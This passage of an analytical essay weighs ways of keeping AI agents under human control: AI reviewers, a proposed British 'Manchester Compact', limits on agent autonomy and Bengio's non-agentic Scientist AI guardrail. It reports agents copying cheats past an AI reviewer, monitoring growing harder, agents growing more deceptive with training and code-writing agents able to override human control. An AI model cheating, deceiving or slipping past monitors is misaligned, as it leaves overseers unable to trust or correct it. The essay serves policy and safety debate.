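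Another problem is that many agents in Vaid's experiment copied cheats even though the reviewer caught nearly all of them. The reviewer is also an AI model, so it may make the same mistakes as the agent, and AISI's results suggest that monitoring is getting harder. Supporters of AI review can answer that people are no better able to catch a well-hidden mistake, which is often true.

Delegation is most convincing for actions that are easy to reverse and for dangers that testers can imitate. Apollo could measure the reviewer's miss rate because it knew which actions were attacks. Nobody could assemble a comparable set of known mistakes for a ten-year research plan.

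### Requiring human control by law

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on governments to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He fears AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". Under the proposed terms, people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how developers manage those risks. The public should also be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

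The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

The best argument for legally requiring careful supervision is that a company that pays for it is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't. A rule that binds all of them removes much of that disadvantage, and a treaty could do the same for countries. Mandatory incident reports would also reveal some hidden mistakes.

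A company could meet a badly written rule in name only, by employing someone to click "approve" all day. Burnham's wording is better because inspectors can test whether someone is able to tell when a system is going wrong, for instance by planting errors. But AISI's findings suggest that this ability is getting harder to provide. A strict law would then effectively ban some systems, which its supporters may consider the right result.

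Human control can also do harm when responses take too long, as with the consent rule that followed the Patriot shootdowns. A useful law would have to specify which decisions need a person and which need only limits set in advance.

Agreement may take a long time. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years without even agreeing to negotiate a binding ban, and software is easier to copy and hide than a missile. Britain's plans are modest so far. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) said the institute wanted to help establish good practice that might later inform formal standards, and wasn't seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Such standards could still have some force if large customers or insurers insisted on them.

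### Building less autonomous systems

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risk to people rises as users give up more control. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, the model chooses between paths, then how to use the program's tools, then which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code, and the system is in control instead of a person. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop short of that level, because an agent free to write and run any code could override human control. They add that errors can cascade when an agent takes many steps.

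Since then, agents that write and run code have become ordinary products. The definition counts them as fully autonomous only if their code goes "beyond predefined constraints". Codex in a sandbox has such constraints, while the same model with full access to a computer has far fewer. The argument is therefore more useful as a reason to limit what agents can access than as a way to separate acceptable products from unacceptable ones.

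Mitchell and colleagues' claim that more autonomy means more risk also doesn't fit the older cases well. Perseverance and Waymo cars are safer because they can avoid rocks or brake without waiting for a human command. People choose the destination, and the machine handles events that happen too quickly for them to respond. The claim is stronger when applied to agents that choose their own subgoals in a domain nobody has mapped.

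*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more radical alternative, Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting on it. One part would generate theories that account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Researchers could use it to design experiments, including ones on how to build more capable AI safely.

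Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was above a limit people had set. This resembles the rule for when a machine should ask for help, except that the estimate comes from a separate system with no task of its own to finish. Using a separate system would avoid one weakness of today's agents, which tend to be overconfident about their own work.

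The estimates would have to be extremely accurate. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the guardrail allows any action with less than a one in 100,000 chance of serious harm, serious harm could still occur as often as once every ten days. Confirming that the estimates were accurate at that level would require reliable records of several hundred thousand actions.

Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make the system both safer and more accurate, because its training has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. They read the evidence as showing that agents, by contrast, tend to become more prone to deception with more training. The 2025 proposal is a research plan, so it supports this expectation with arguments rather than results from a working system of that size.

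A prediction can also affect what it predicts. If many people believe a forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system answer as if it didn't exist or couldn't affect the world, and that a second copy withhold answers that might influence events harmfully.

Those precautions address the system's own behaviour. The system is designed not to be an agent, but its users may want one and could build it from the system. A user could ask which of a thousand possible actions would be most likely to make money, have a simple program carry out the best one, and ask again. Bengio and colleagues recognise that competition makes developers less cautious, and the same competition would give people a strong reason to build such agents. Preventing this would probably take a legal restriction as well as a safer design.
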